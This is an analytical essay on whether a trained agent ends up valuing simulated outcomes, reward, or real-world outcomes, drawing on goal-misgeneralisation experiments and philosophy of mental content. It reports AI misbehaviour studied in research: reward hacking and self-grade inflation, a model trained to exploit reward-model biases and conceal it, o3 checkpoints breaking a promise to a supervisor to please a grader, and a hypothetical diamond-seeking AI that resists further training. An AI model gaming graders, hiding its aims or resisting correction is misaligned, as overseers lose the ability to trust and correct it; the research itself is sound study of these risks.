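The choice of algorithm also matters. In the discussion of *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a reader objected that some systems maximise reward directly, citing AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run, and programs like AlphaGo that search through future moves. Turner accepts the point about AIXI, on which Ring and Orseau modelled their agents, but doubts that real training leads towards anything like it. Whether the objection holds for tree search depends largely on what "reward" means. AlphaZero searches only through board positions, so the reward it maximises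 is a win under the rules of the game. In this respect, it resembles a current-reward-function agent.

Turner concedes two points relevant to language models. If an agent trains on many different tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, thinking about reward may help with all of them, while thinking about mazes helps only with mazes. He also acknowledges, in a 2025 note, that a language model begins reinforcement learning with ideas about reward that it picked up from text, so training could strengthen them from the start. He thinks the question should be tested by experiment.

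### When nobody computes a reward

An arm with U_rew that is certain nobody will compute a reward has no reason to prefer any movement. But in the workshop it may not be certain. Let q be the probability it gives to somebody's still scoring its work. The expected reward of a plan is then

q × (reward if somebody is scoring) + (1 − q) × 0

and the plan that is best when q is 1 is also best for any q above 0. The arm goes on filling the bin on the slight chance that it counts.

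This holds only if the arm values nothing else. Suppose ten blocks would earn a reward of 10, and the arm also has a slight preference for keeping still, worth 0.01. It stops working once q falls below 0.001. A preference too weak to affect its behavior in training can therefore determine what the agent does once it becomes confident that no one is scoring.

It is also unclear what would count as reward at that point. An arm that valued only the number in its original training run could no longer affect it, but one that valued reward from any source might have a reason to switch the scoring program back on. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) broadly defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A monitor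 that watches the model in deployment counts as a grader, so the goal could persist after training ends.

They argue that without a grader, nothing ties a reward-seeker's behaviour to what its developers intended. They also distinguish models that value reward for its own sake from models that pursue it to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding modification. The second kind of model can stop trying to please graders once the graders can no longer affect anything it cares about.

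### Language models and their graders

Researchers can deliberately give a language model a reward-directed goal. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a copy of a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal this. Reward models are networks used in place of human judges. Such a goal is therefore possible, but it is harder to show that ordinary training produces one.

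Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, gave two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, control over their own reward. The models classified film reviews, did single-digit arithmetic and wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles, in training runs of 500 rounds. In the *control* condition, an external measure of accuracy set the reward. In the *honest* condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the *selfgrade* condition, this grade was the reward.

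On summaries, Llama's reward in the selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Self-grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so much of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. On film reviews, where right and wrong are clearer, self-grades in the selfgrade condition exceeded accuracy by only about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right.

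Africa and Ting call this wireheading, since the models gained reward by controlling how it was measured. But the result doesn't show that the models were aiming at reward. Training reinforced high grades, so a model that had only learned to write high numbers would produce the same results, as Turner's account predicts. The same doubt applies to *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, which reports that models often learned to exploit flaws in four training games, including one that allowed reward tampering.

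Højmark and colleagues avoid this problem by changing what a model believes about its grader. They train one copy of the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers in which the automated grader prefers one coding style and the company's leadership prefers the opposite. Another copy trains on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents describe each party's preferences but not how models behave, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate. If each copy then writes code in the style it believes the grader prefers, its beliefs about the grader are affecting what it does. The two parties have to disagree because, in early trials with only one party, models assumed that the others shared its preference.

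To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that they had trained to please a known party. The version trained to please the grader used a certain Python construction 81 percentage points more often when the grader preferred it and users didn't than when users preferred it and the grader didn't. The method usually identified the right party, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations. They think this version had learned the intended preference poorly.

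They then tested checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence on style grew during training, while the balance between the other parties changed little. The growth was clear in two of the four main evaluations and uncertain in the other two.

In an honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. Højmark and colleagues compared documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and leadership wanted honesty against documents that swapped these preferences.

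| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| **Early** | 40% | 24% |
| **Late** | 87% | 9% |

A fixed habit can't easily explain the late checkpoint's results, because both copies had the same history of rewards and differed only in the documents they had read afterwards. The tests also took place outside training, so the models were deferring to a grader that could not reward them. The arm might likewise fill a bin in case it is being scored. Practice at cheating on tests for a higher score had a similar effect, raising the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

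These results are the best evidence so far that training can push a model towards something like U_rew, but they don't establish that it values reward for its own sake. A model with U_world might also follow the grader if it expected a low score to change its goals. Højmark and colleagues say their measure doesn't separate these cases. In the online discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a reader doubted that invented documents would keep working on more capable models, which may notice that the claims are false.

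Models sometimes state this aim explicitly. OpenAI published reasoning in which a model facing a test about a falsified survey writes that "we only care about grade for this conversation". The model uses "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably, so even an explicit statement could refer to the number that updates the network, the grader's approval, or a pass mark. A model can also mention a grader without acting for its sake. To separate these cases, *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses a second model to read the reasoning and record separately whether it mentions the grader, gives the grader as a reason to answer, or expresses suspicion of a test.

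Safety training may weaken the tendency. In the comments on *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a reader noticed that the released version of o3 scored lower than two checkpoints from its training, and tentatively attributed this to safety training in between. OpenAI's researchers have also seen reasoning about reward increase when further capabilities training followed safety training, though they haven't studied this in depth. A lower score is hard to interpret, because the model may care less about its grader or may have learned that graders mark such reasoning down. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeker that correctly anticipates its grader will score well, so training will have nothing to correct.

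## The view that the goal is about the real world

The arm's network receives only numbers, such as camera pixel values and joint angles. U_world, the goal of having real blocks in real bins, is about something for which those numbers are only evidence. Designers can build an agent whose goal is about more than its inputs, but it is less clear what the goal is about when the agent learned everything it knows about blocks in a simulator.

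### Goals about a model of the world

People often care about things they can't see. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight as he writes. He infers that they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. He bases this judgement on his mental model of them, and he would avoid any illusion that stopped the model from matching their real condition.

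He proposes agents that work in two steps. The agent first chooses a program q to explain its history h of actions and observations, by the same rule that selects the simulated world in his later test-world proposal. This program is the agent's world model, and it has internal states that the agent never observes directly. Writing z for a sequence of those states, the utility of the history is

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

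where the sum runs over every possible z. P(z | h, q) is the probability that the world went through those states, given what the agent has done and seen, and u_q(h, z) is how good that would be.

One of his examples, refitted for the arm, shows why such an agent keeps its camera clear. A machine holds the bin on the left or on the right. Every fourth step it picks a side at random, and the bin stays there until the next pick. At each step the arm has to choose a side and release a block before it sees where the bin will be. A block in the bin is worth 1 and a miss is worth 0. If the arm watches the bin, it knows the right side on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, so it expects

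(3 × 1 + 1 × ½) / 4 = 0.875

per step. Suppose the arm could tape a photograph of a full bin over the lens. It would soon lose track of the real bin and have to guess every time, for an expected 0.5. A goal about the camera image would favour the photograph, but the model-based arm would lose 0.375 per step by using it, so it leaves the lens alone.

This incentive to keep watching comes from uncertainty. If the bin moved on a fixed schedule that the arm had already learned, covering the camera would neither help nor harm the arm. Hibbard shows the effect in two small examples but doesn't prove it for a broad class of agents.

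Writing the utility function is also difficult because the designer has to do it before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard proposes giving the agent a specification, perhaps a description or some pictures, which it tries to match to a structure in its model once it has one. The specification may match nothing or several things. For the arm, the specification might be "small cubes that the gripper can lift". After training in a simulator, the best match in the arm's model is the variable that tracks simulated blocks. Hibbard notes that the utility function in his own example refers to a variable in the agent's model and not to the one in the actual environment. His method therefore makes the arm's goal refer to the block in its model rather than to the image of a block, but it doesn't settle whether that block is real.

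Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts that the method needs an accurate model, but replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler and more serious problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. The arm's mistake is harder to catch during training, because its model could predict every image in the simulator correctly and still be wrong about what produces the images.

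Hibbard also says that when he watches a film, what he sees updates his model of a make-believe world but not his model of the real one. An agent that kept two such models could also treat a simulator as make-believe. But people know a lot about the world before they see their first film, while the arm has only ever seen its simulator.

### What a model's variables point to

A latent variable is one that a model infers without observing it directly. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* (2020) argues that human values are mostly about latent variables, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, and not about the light that reaches the eye. This makes it hard to say what the values depend on. People want others to be happy, not just look happy, so their values seem to depend on the actual state of the world. But people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields,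 so the values can't take a complete physical description as their input. Their inputs are the objects in a person's model, some of which may not exist. For example, a man may want ghosts to actually be happy, not just to believe that they are, but if there are no ghosts, nothing in the world could satisfy that desire.

The *pointers problem* is to work out what in the world, if anything, the latent variables in a model correspond to, and what "correspond" means here. Wentworth thinks some of these variables clearly do correspond to something. For example, you can learn about other trees by examining one, and an alien with a very different model of the world could notice the same repeating pattern.

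Other latent variables may only be convenient summaries. Many psychologists think that depression is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another, with no single hidden cause. People still find it useful to think of depression as one thing, and they want to be rid of it. An AI that modelled each symptom separately might treat them very well without a variable for depression. The arm's concept of a block could similarly summarize the positions and contact forces that a physics engine computes. If so, the concept will apply in the workshop only to the extent that real blocks combine the same properties.

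Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when a latent variable in one model must also be recoverable from another. Suppose that an engineer and the arm each have a model of what two cameras, pointed at the same block, will show. The engineer's model includes the block's position. The theorem has these conditions:

- Both models give the same probability to every possible pair of images.
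- In each model, the latent variables explain everything that the two images have in common. Once you know them, one image tells you nothing more about the other.
- Either image alone is enough to work out the engineer's variable.

In a bare scene with one block, the block's position roughly meets the conditions. The arm's latent variables may look nothing like the engineer's, but the position can be computed from them, because both images reveal the position and the images share information only through the arm's variables. When the conditions hold only approximately, so does the result. Wentworth and Lorell show that nothing weaker than the third condition would guarantee it.

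This is encouraging about whether an arm trained in a simulator will represent a block's position, but it doesn't help us tell whether the arm will represent the block as real or simulated. If the simulator gets friction or lighting wrong, the arm and an engineer who knows the workshop will predict different images, so the first condition fails. If the simulator is perfect, neither image shows whether the block is real, so the third condition fails for that variable. The theorem then gives no reason to expect the arm's model to represent the difference between a real block and a simulated one. Improving the simulator makes the arm's concept of a block more accurate but leaves fewer clues about whether the block it is handling is real.

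### Concepts that come before the reward

The arm may not need to represent the difference between simulated and real blocks. If its network has a single concept that covers both, then reward for binning simulated blocks could produce a goal that also covers both. The arm would then fill real bins in the workshop, as its designers hoped. But this goal isn't quite U_world, because an arm that values both kinds equally would give up one real block for a million simulated ones.

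An agent is more likely to form a goal specifically about real things if it has a concept of them before it earns any reward. Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) describes a training process that makes an AI value diamonds by having it learn the concept first and earn reward afterward. Turner chose diamonds because they are much simpler than human values. The AI in his scenario eventually kills everyone, which he allows because the exercise is only about whether designers can get an AI to value what they chose.

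First, a network learns to predict a large dataset with more diamonds in it than usual, and so acquires a concept of a diamond. It then learns to control a robot by imitating people who acted in a simulator, some of whom went towards diamonds because they wanted them, and its developers transfer this skill to the real world. After that, they start to reward the AI for approaching diamonds. They also swap in decoys, such as a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object, and penalise it for approaching them. Since the network already represents diamonds, the smallest change that fits all these rewards is probably to connect that concept to moving forward.

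The developers then set harder tasks, from mazes to chess, each ending near a diamond. Turner expects the goal to grow stronger with every success. The goal starts to form before the AI knows that it is in training, so the AI can't be approaching diamonds just to please its trainers. By the time it understands the training process, it already values diamonds, and it acts to stop further training from changing that. Turner presents this as a plausible story with many made-up details, and leaves open whether the right concept would form and whether the goal would attach to it.

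The decoys teach the AI to tell diamonds from sapphires, but not real diamonds from simulated ones. The story relies on the earlier data and on rewards that the AI earns with a real body to teach that second distinction. If every reward came from a simulator, a goal about diamond-like objects in simulators would fit the rewards as well as a goal about real diamonds. Developers could add simulated diamonds to the decoys, but only in a setting where the AI meets both real and simulated diamonds and can tell them apart.

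Language-model agents already learn in the order that Turner recommends. Before such a model issues its first refund in a simulated shop, it has learned from text what customers and money are and how people come to harm. Some evidence suggests that networks and people form similar concepts. Wentworth and Lorell point out that researchers find recognisable human concepts inside networks, and that grafting parts of one network onto another often works. They add that babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things the word might mean. Reward could likewise attach a goal to the concept of a customer that the model learned from writing about real people. That would require less change to the model than building a new concept for the programs that play customers in the simulator.

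This makes U_world more plausible for a language model than for the block arm. But the same text also describes novels, role-playing games, software tests and staff training exercises, so the model also starts with a concept of a pretend customer. If the model detects that the shop is artificial, that concept fits better, and the reward might then strengthen a goal of doing well in exercises.

### Whether designers can aim a goal at the world

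Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the research institute MIRI, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that nobody knows how to make a system care about a chosen thing in its environment. Training works through sensory inputs, rewards and measures of error. Developers can use these to shape how a system responds to its inputs, but he says there is no known way to use them to point part of the system at a particular object behind those inputs. For example, whatever a webcam shows, something terrible could be happening out of view.

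Yudkowsky allows that a system's goal could come to be about the environment by accident, and he thinks this partly happened with humans. So his argument is compatible with an arm that has U_world, but it implies that designers who wanted U_world couldn't count on getting it. He adds that they have no general way to verify a system's inner goal from its behaviour.

He also thinks that training corrects mistaken beliefs but not mistaken goals. An arm that is wrong about friction will drop blocks and lose reward, so training will fix the error. An arm that has U_sim when its designers wanted U_world doesn't drop more blocks or lose reward because of it, so training won't correct the goal.

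Turner's proposal addresses part of this objection. Learning to predict images and text corrects a bad concept of a diamond, because a network with a bad concept predicts badly. But it can't correct a reward that later attaches to the wrong concept. The remaining disagreement is about how reliably reward attaches to the intended concept rather than to something else present at the time.

Both sides cite human beings as evidence. Turner observes that some people come to value diamonds without anyone giving them an exact definition of a diamond. Yudkowsky observes that natural selection favoured reproductive success but produced creatures that mostly pursue other things. The two observations are consistent. People show that a learned goal can be about real objects, and also that it can differ from what the process was selecting for. Turner's observation supports the claim that U_world is possible,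 but a designer also needs the agent to learn the intended goal.

Critics have raised more specific problems with the diamond story. An AI that approaches diamonds also approaches glittering things and stones cut in a certain style, so its goal could become either of these, or being near diamonds, instead of there being more diamonds. The decoys are meant to rule out some of these goals, and others could form alongside the intended one without replacing it. In his essay, Turner himself expects the AI to want to be near diamonds and look at them, and to have a strong drive for power and a weaker interest in reward.

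These additional goals cause trouble once the AI examines its motives and tries to reconcile them. Turner thinks the goals about diamonds will prevail because every task strengthened them. The critics doubt that strength settles the outcome. Someone may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only slightly uneasy about it, yet decide on reflection that the unease was right. Tasks that need real thought also reward learning about the world and using memory well, and the AI might eventually care mostly about goals of that sort.

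One reader of the essay questioned whether the order of training matters as much as Turner's argument requires. The reader suggested that very large networks change only slightly with each update, and that each update strengthens everything in the network that would have helped, whether or not it was learned first. The reader was unsure how this works out in practice. If the suggestion is right, a concept gains little from being learned early, and an arm trained in a simulator might end up with a mix of U_sim, U_rew and U_world.

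### When the agent learns that its blocks are simulated

One of the essay's open questions is what happens if the AI believes it is a robot and then realises that it is a program running across a server farm. Its goal of being near diamonds made sense for something with a body in one place, but a program spread over many machines isn't obviously near anything.

An arm with U_world faces a similar problem if it ever finds out that its training world is simulated. De Blanc (2011) studies the general problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, where an agent has a goal that refers to things in its model of the world and then adopts a better model that may not contain those things. In De Blanc's example, an agent that models the world with classical physics tries to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. When it switches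 to quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms.

His solution is to translate the new model, O_1, into the old one, O_0. He looks for a map φ that takes each state of O_1 to a state of O_0, or to a probability distribution over several states. If U is a utility function over the states of O_0, the value of a new state s is the expected value of U over the old states it maps to, or U(φ(s)) if it maps to only one.

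To choose φ, he also looks for a second map, ψ, that runs from the old model back to the new one. Let T^x be the table of probabilities with which action x leads from one state to another, and let A be the table of probabilities for what the agent observes in each state. A good pair of maps makes these hold as closely as possible:

ψ T_0^x φ ≈ T_1^x for every action x

A_0 φ ≈ A_1

The first line means that if you translate a state of the new model into the old one, predict the effect of an action there, and translate back, you should get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The second means that corresponding states should look the same to the agent. De Blanc adds the same requirements in the opposite direction. A computer then searches for the pair of translations with the smallest total mismatch, using how the states behave and ignoring their names.

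He tried it on an agent that believes it is in a corridor four squares long and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten searches, each end of the new corridor mapped to the same end of the old one, and the middle square mapped about equally to the two old squares between the ends. The right-hand end kept its utility of 1 and every other square got 0, as one would hope.

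The same method gives a less familiar result for the arm. Suppose the old model has two states, block in the bin and block out, and a camera always shows which is true. The new model has a simulated block and a real one, and it also represents whether the camera and gripper are connected to the simulator or the workshop. The arm can either place the block it is connected to or wait.

| Camera and gripper connected to | Simulated block | Real block | Camera shows | Old state | Utility |
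|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | In the bin | Out | Full bin | In the bin | 1 |
| Simulator | Out | In the bin | Empty bin | Out | 0 |
| Workshop | In the bin | Out | Empty bin | Out | 0 |
| Workshop | Out | In the bin | Full bin | In the bin | 1 |

Under any other map, the old model would predict a full bin when the camera shows an empty one, or the reverse. So "block" comes to mean whichever block the camera shows and the gripper can move, which is a pattern of bits in a computer's memory during training and a piece of wood in the workshop. This goal differs from both U_sim and U_world because it concerns only simulated blocks while the arm is connected to the simulator, and only real ones once the arm is in the workshop.

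The example also has the earlier problem with the camera. The old model did not represent the possibility of a misleading camera, so a state in which a photograph of a full bin covers the lens would map to "in the bin". An old model that did represent this possibility, like the models in Hibbard's examples, might avoid the problem.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and impractical for large models. The method also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and motors, but a robot arm that moves from a simulator to a workshop gets a new camera. A trained network also doesn't come with a procedure for translating its goals. After the discovery, its concept of a block might apply to bits, to physical blocks or to nothing, depending on how the concept formed and what happens next.

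On Putnam's premise that reference depends on causal contact, the arm's goal would most naturally be about bits if it learned about blocks only by handling simulated ones. Training after the discovery would also favor that goal, because an arm that stopped caring about simulated blocks might stop filling the bin, and training would then change it. The exception is an arm with U_world that fills the bin to get into a workshop, since it would still earn full reward.

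An agent's goal is more likely to be about physical blocks if it learned the concept of a block before training in the simulator. An agent that had read about blocks and seen pictures of real ones could conclude that it had been practicing with imitations, and keep the same goal. A language model that learns that its customers were programs is in much the same position, because it would have a reason to lose interest in the simulated customers but not in real ones.

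A goal can also end up applying to nothing. Suppose the arm values the blocks it has been handling, but only if they are solid objects. The simulated blocks aren't solid, and the real ones aren't the blocks it handled. The man who wanted ghosts to be happy is in the same position. So is a diamond-making AI whose designers wrote its goal in terms of indivisible carbon atoms, once it learns that atoms have parts and no diamond in its new model fits the goal.

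Such an agent wouldn't necessarily stop acting. An arm that values only solid blocks might keep filling the bin in case its blocks were solid after all, just as an arm with U_rew might keep working on the slight chance of a score. An agent with several goals could also lose one and act on the rest. Someone who stops believing in ghosts usually keeps looking after their family, unless they did so because of that belief.

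More knowledge doesn't always settle which of these readings is right. A diamond-making AI that understands nuclear physics knows that carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon and has two more neutrons. It still has to decide whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. Similarly, an arm could know everything about how the simulator stores a block and still have no fact that settles whether that is the sort of block it values.

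Designers could try to keep this decision for themselves by training the agent to ask them whenever the meaning of its goal becomes unclear. The agent would then also have to work out who its designers are. If it was trained in a simulated company, the supervisor it learned to ask is also part of the simulation.

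## The view that training leaves the matter undecided

U_sim, U_rew and U_world agree on the score of every training history, so nothing in the reward favours one of them over the others. The arm may therefore have acquired none of them in particular. On this view it has learned to fill bins, and there is no further fact about whether it does so for the sake of simulated blocks, reward or real blocks. A separating case might settle the question by forcing the arm to act one way or another, or it might leave it open.

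### A policy that represents no outcome

The view is easiest to accept for a very simple robot arm. Suppose training produced a network that in effect follows four rules. It moves the gripper towards a dark square that appears to one side, lowers the gripper when the square is directly below, closes the fingers when they touch something, and carries anything they are holding to the bin and lets go. Each rule maps an observation to a movement. The network doesn't count the blocks in the bin or predict what its movements will bring about.

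In a workshop where nobody computes a reward, this arm fills the real bin, as an arm with U_world would. If a technician adds a caption to the simulated camera image saying that the blocks are simulated, the arm can't read it, so it carries on, as an arm with U_sim or U_rew would. It doesn't respond to an offer of a million simulated blocks. Its behaviour fits different goals in different cases because none of those goals produces it. It still has a learned goal in the modest sense that it gets blocks into the bin from many starting positions, but that goal is no more specific than "blocks in the bin".

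Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a formal test to tell goal-directed behaviour from a fixed routine. They check whether a system's path is better predicted by assuming that it is pursuing some reward function or that it is just executing a fixed policy. They tried this in a small grid world where the possible goals were the squares the system could reach. One system went to the square where the goal had been during training, although the goal had since moved. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that this system was pursuing a goal, though the wrong one. The probability was 0.07 for a system that had memorised one route and moved at random when it started elsewhere.

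The same method shows what watching the block arm in training can't settle. Let τ be a path, and let η(R) be the probability that an observer gives to goal R before seeing the path. For two goals R₁ and R₂,

P(R₁ | τ) / P(R₂ | τ) = [p(τ | R₁) / p(τ | R₂)] × [η(R₁) / η(R₂)]

Every training path is equally likely under all three goals, so the first bracket is always 1, and watching more training never changes the observer's odds. Any reason to favor one goal has to come from η, that is, from beliefs about what networks tend to learn.

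### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues also ran the first experiments to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation in deep reinforcement learning. They trained agents on arcade-style games with randomly generated levels, then changed the levels so that two goals that had always coincided no longer did.

| Game | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CoinRun** | A coin worth 10 points always lies at the right-hand end. | The coin lies in a random place. | Ran to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. |
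| **Maze with cheese** | The cheese is always in the upper right corner. | The cheese lies in a random place. | Went to the upper right corner. |
| **Maze with a line** | The goal is a yellow diagonal line. | The maze holds a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. | Went to the gem 89% of the time. |
| **Keys and chests** | There are twice as many chests as keys, and only opening chests earns reward. | There are twice as many keys as chests. | Went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. |

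The reward was correct in every game, and the agents remained competent. The CoinRun agent, for example, still got past the obstacles while heading to the wrong place.

In one sense, the CoinRun agent clearly had a goal other than the coin before anyone moved the coin. Once training stops, a network's parameters fix its response to every possible image, including images it will never receive. The agent was already disposed to run past a misplaced coin, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. So if a frozen network can detect the difference between two outcomes, it is wrong to say that nothing is settled until a case separates them.

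The claim is more plausible for an agent that keeps learning. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in the altered levels, with no information about reward there, and ended up with the intended goal. Its behaviour afterwards is poor evidence of the goal it arrived with, because those levels helped form its later goal.

An agent's dispositions may also fail to form a single goal. The CoinRun agent had an *actor*, which chose its movements, and a *critic*, which estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and they did not noticeably change when a coin was present. To test whether the actor also favored the end of the level, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall. An agent seeking the place with the highest estimate would have stopped at the wall, but this one ran straight through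 it all 114 times it got there.

The actor had apparently learned to go right and the critic to value being at the wall. Even if only the actor's goal counts, because only the actor controls the agent, a separating case can rule out one description of that goal and leave several others. Moving the coin left both "go right" and "go to the wall" as possible goals, and it took another test to separate them.

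More varied training changes which goal an agent learns. When 2% of the CoinRun training levels had the coin in a random place, agents went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough to produce an agent that sought coins anywhere.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* why a few levels that separate the intended goal from a substitute may not be enough to rule out the substitute. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1, and let α be the proportion of training levels in which the two goals require different behavior. A policy that pursues the substitute perfectly loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. If training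 stops once a policy is within ε of the best score, and α is no larger than ε, training can end with this policy. For example, if one level in 200 separates the goals and training stops within 0.01 of the best score, pursuing the substitute lowers the average score by at most 0.005.

In experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, agents trained on randomly drawn levels needed about 10% of those levels to separate the goals in two games, and about 1% in a third, to behave as intended. The researchers got better results by concentrating training on levels with high *regret*, the gap between the best possible score and the agent's own. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is out of its usual place, so it gets more practice on those levels. The most capable version of this method, which was given the best possible score for every level, produced the intended behaviour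 in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals.

Although regret-based training could teach the arm to follow the blocks rather than, say, a mark on the table that was always beside them, it can't make the arm value real blocks instead of simulated ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that developers can train in the separating levels and that the reward is reliable there, but every level in the arm's simulator contains only simulated blocks. An arm with U_sim and an arm with U_world that mistakes those blocks for real ones both have zero regret if they fill the bin as well as possible.

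Designers could put a version of the distinction between simulated and real outcomes inside the simulator. They might add a simulated screen that shows blocks in bins, and reward the arm only for blocks outside the screen. But whether the arm would apply that lesson to its own surroundings would still depend on how its goal generalises.

### What a frog's brain says about flies

Philosophers have long argued over a similar ambiguity in animals. A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving, and usually gets a fly. They disagree about whether the signal in the frog's brain that triggers the snap represents a fly, food, or a small dark moving thing. Proponents of teleosemantics look for the answer in the history of selection. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) extends the idea to language models by treating training as a form of artificial selection, in which a configuration of weights gets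 its function from its role in reducing the training error.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Jerry Fodor objected that selection can't determine whether a frog's perception represents flies or dark dots. If the two always occur together in the frog's habitat, snapping at one is as useful as snapping at the other. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. Hearts both pump and thump, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so only pumping is the heart's function.

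This reply doesn't completely solve the problem, because both the dot and the food helped to cause the frog's success. The frog got fed by responding to dots. The arm's history has the same structure:

gripper opens → simulated block lands in bin → scoring code returns +1 → training strengthens the policy

Every step helped to shape the network, so the training history fits both "simulated block" and "reward" as descriptions of what the network values. It also fits "block", if that word covers simulated blocks. Real blocks played no part in this history unless engineers trained many arms and kept the ones that worked best with real blocks in a workshop.

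The main versions of teleosemantics differ on which point in such a history matters. They concern animals and people, so applying them to the arm is an extrapolation.

**Ruth Millikan** asks what had to be present for the animal's use of the signal to bring the benefit that selection favoured. For the frog, the answer is food, because swallowing a dark pellet does it no good. For the arm, it would be something like "a thing that earns a point in the bin", which is closest to U_rew. Millikan leaves out background conditions that never vary, such as gravity in the frog's case, so she would presumably also leave out the fact that every block was simulated.

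**Fred Dretske** holds that a state represents whatever it acquired the function of indicating. On his strict definition, a signal indicates something only if, given suitable background conditions, that thing is certain to be present whenever the signal occurs. In the simulator, a reliable block signal would indicate simulated blocks and never real ones, which favours U_sim, but it would also indicate a pattern of pixels. Dretske saw this problem in bacteria whose internal magnets steer them away from oxygen, since the magnets indicate both the direction of magnetic north and the direction of oxygen-free mud. He suggested that only a creature able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing can represent the thing itself. An arm that could learn to find blocks by touch would come closer to meeting that requirement than one that could only use its camera.

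**Karen Neander** holds that a perceptual signal represents what the system was selected to respond to. A frog's eyes can't detect nutrition, so on her account their signal represents something small, dark and moving. The arm's network responds to a block's size, shape and position, and whether the block was simulated never made any difference to that response. Her theory therefore suggests that the network represents a block, whether simulated or real.

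Neander's treatment of an invented colour supports this reading. Something is "grue" if it is green and has been observed before 2040, or if it is blue and has not. All the green things that shaped our eyes were also grue, but a visual system that can't detect dates can't be responding to grueness. By the same reasoning, a network that can't detect that a block is simulated responds to blocks and not to simulated blocks. Martinez, reviewing Neander's *A Mark of the Mental*, objects that statements about causes depend on context. In some contexts, we can reasonably say that a toad's visual system responds to bugs by responding to how they look. If so, Neander's theory can't make content more definite than the causes are.

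These accounts mainly concern what a perceptual signal represents, and having a goal takes more than perception. David Papineau starts with desires, and says that a desire is for the effect that led selection to favour it. For the arm, that effect could again be any step in the chain from the block in the bin to the point that followed. Papineau accepts that content may be indeterminate in creatures without separate beliefs and desires.

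*Living with semantic indeterminacy* (Bergman 2024) argues that indeterminacy may be a real feature of some representations rather than a defect in the theory. A state would then have a set of candidate contents, each of which meets the theory's conditions. The arm's set might include "simulated block", "block" and "thing that earns a point", but not "camera". Bergman's account is perhaps the most precise form of the view that training leaves the matter undecided.

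A case that separates the candidate interpretations of what an agent values might not rule any of them out. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, which acquire a mutation that lets them see red and enjoy it. Every morning they climb a hill to look at something red, and so avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it keeps them away from snorf. If someone plants a red flag among the snorf, Millikan's and Neander's theories both imply that the kimu will walk up to it, but they differ on whether the kimu are making an error. On Millikan's theory, the kimu have mistaken the place for one with fewer snorf, while on Neander's they have correctly seen something red.

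An arm that picks up a real block has likewise made a mistake if its signal means "simulated block", but not if it means "block". If the arm can't notice or correct mistakes, this difference in meaning doesn't affect what it does. Two arms with identical parameters would also behave identically even if one had trained in a simulator and the other in a workshop, although teleosemantics could assign their states different contents. The history of selection can therefore settle what a state represents without giving designers any new information about what the agent will do.

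### Whether learning breaks the tie

Training can favor one goal over another even when both earn the same reward. Langosco and colleagues expect a network to learn a substitute goal when it is easier to learn than the intended one. The substitute might be easier because it uses simpler features or features that suit the network's design, or because it provides more frequent feedback. Keys, for instance, were easier to get than opened chests.

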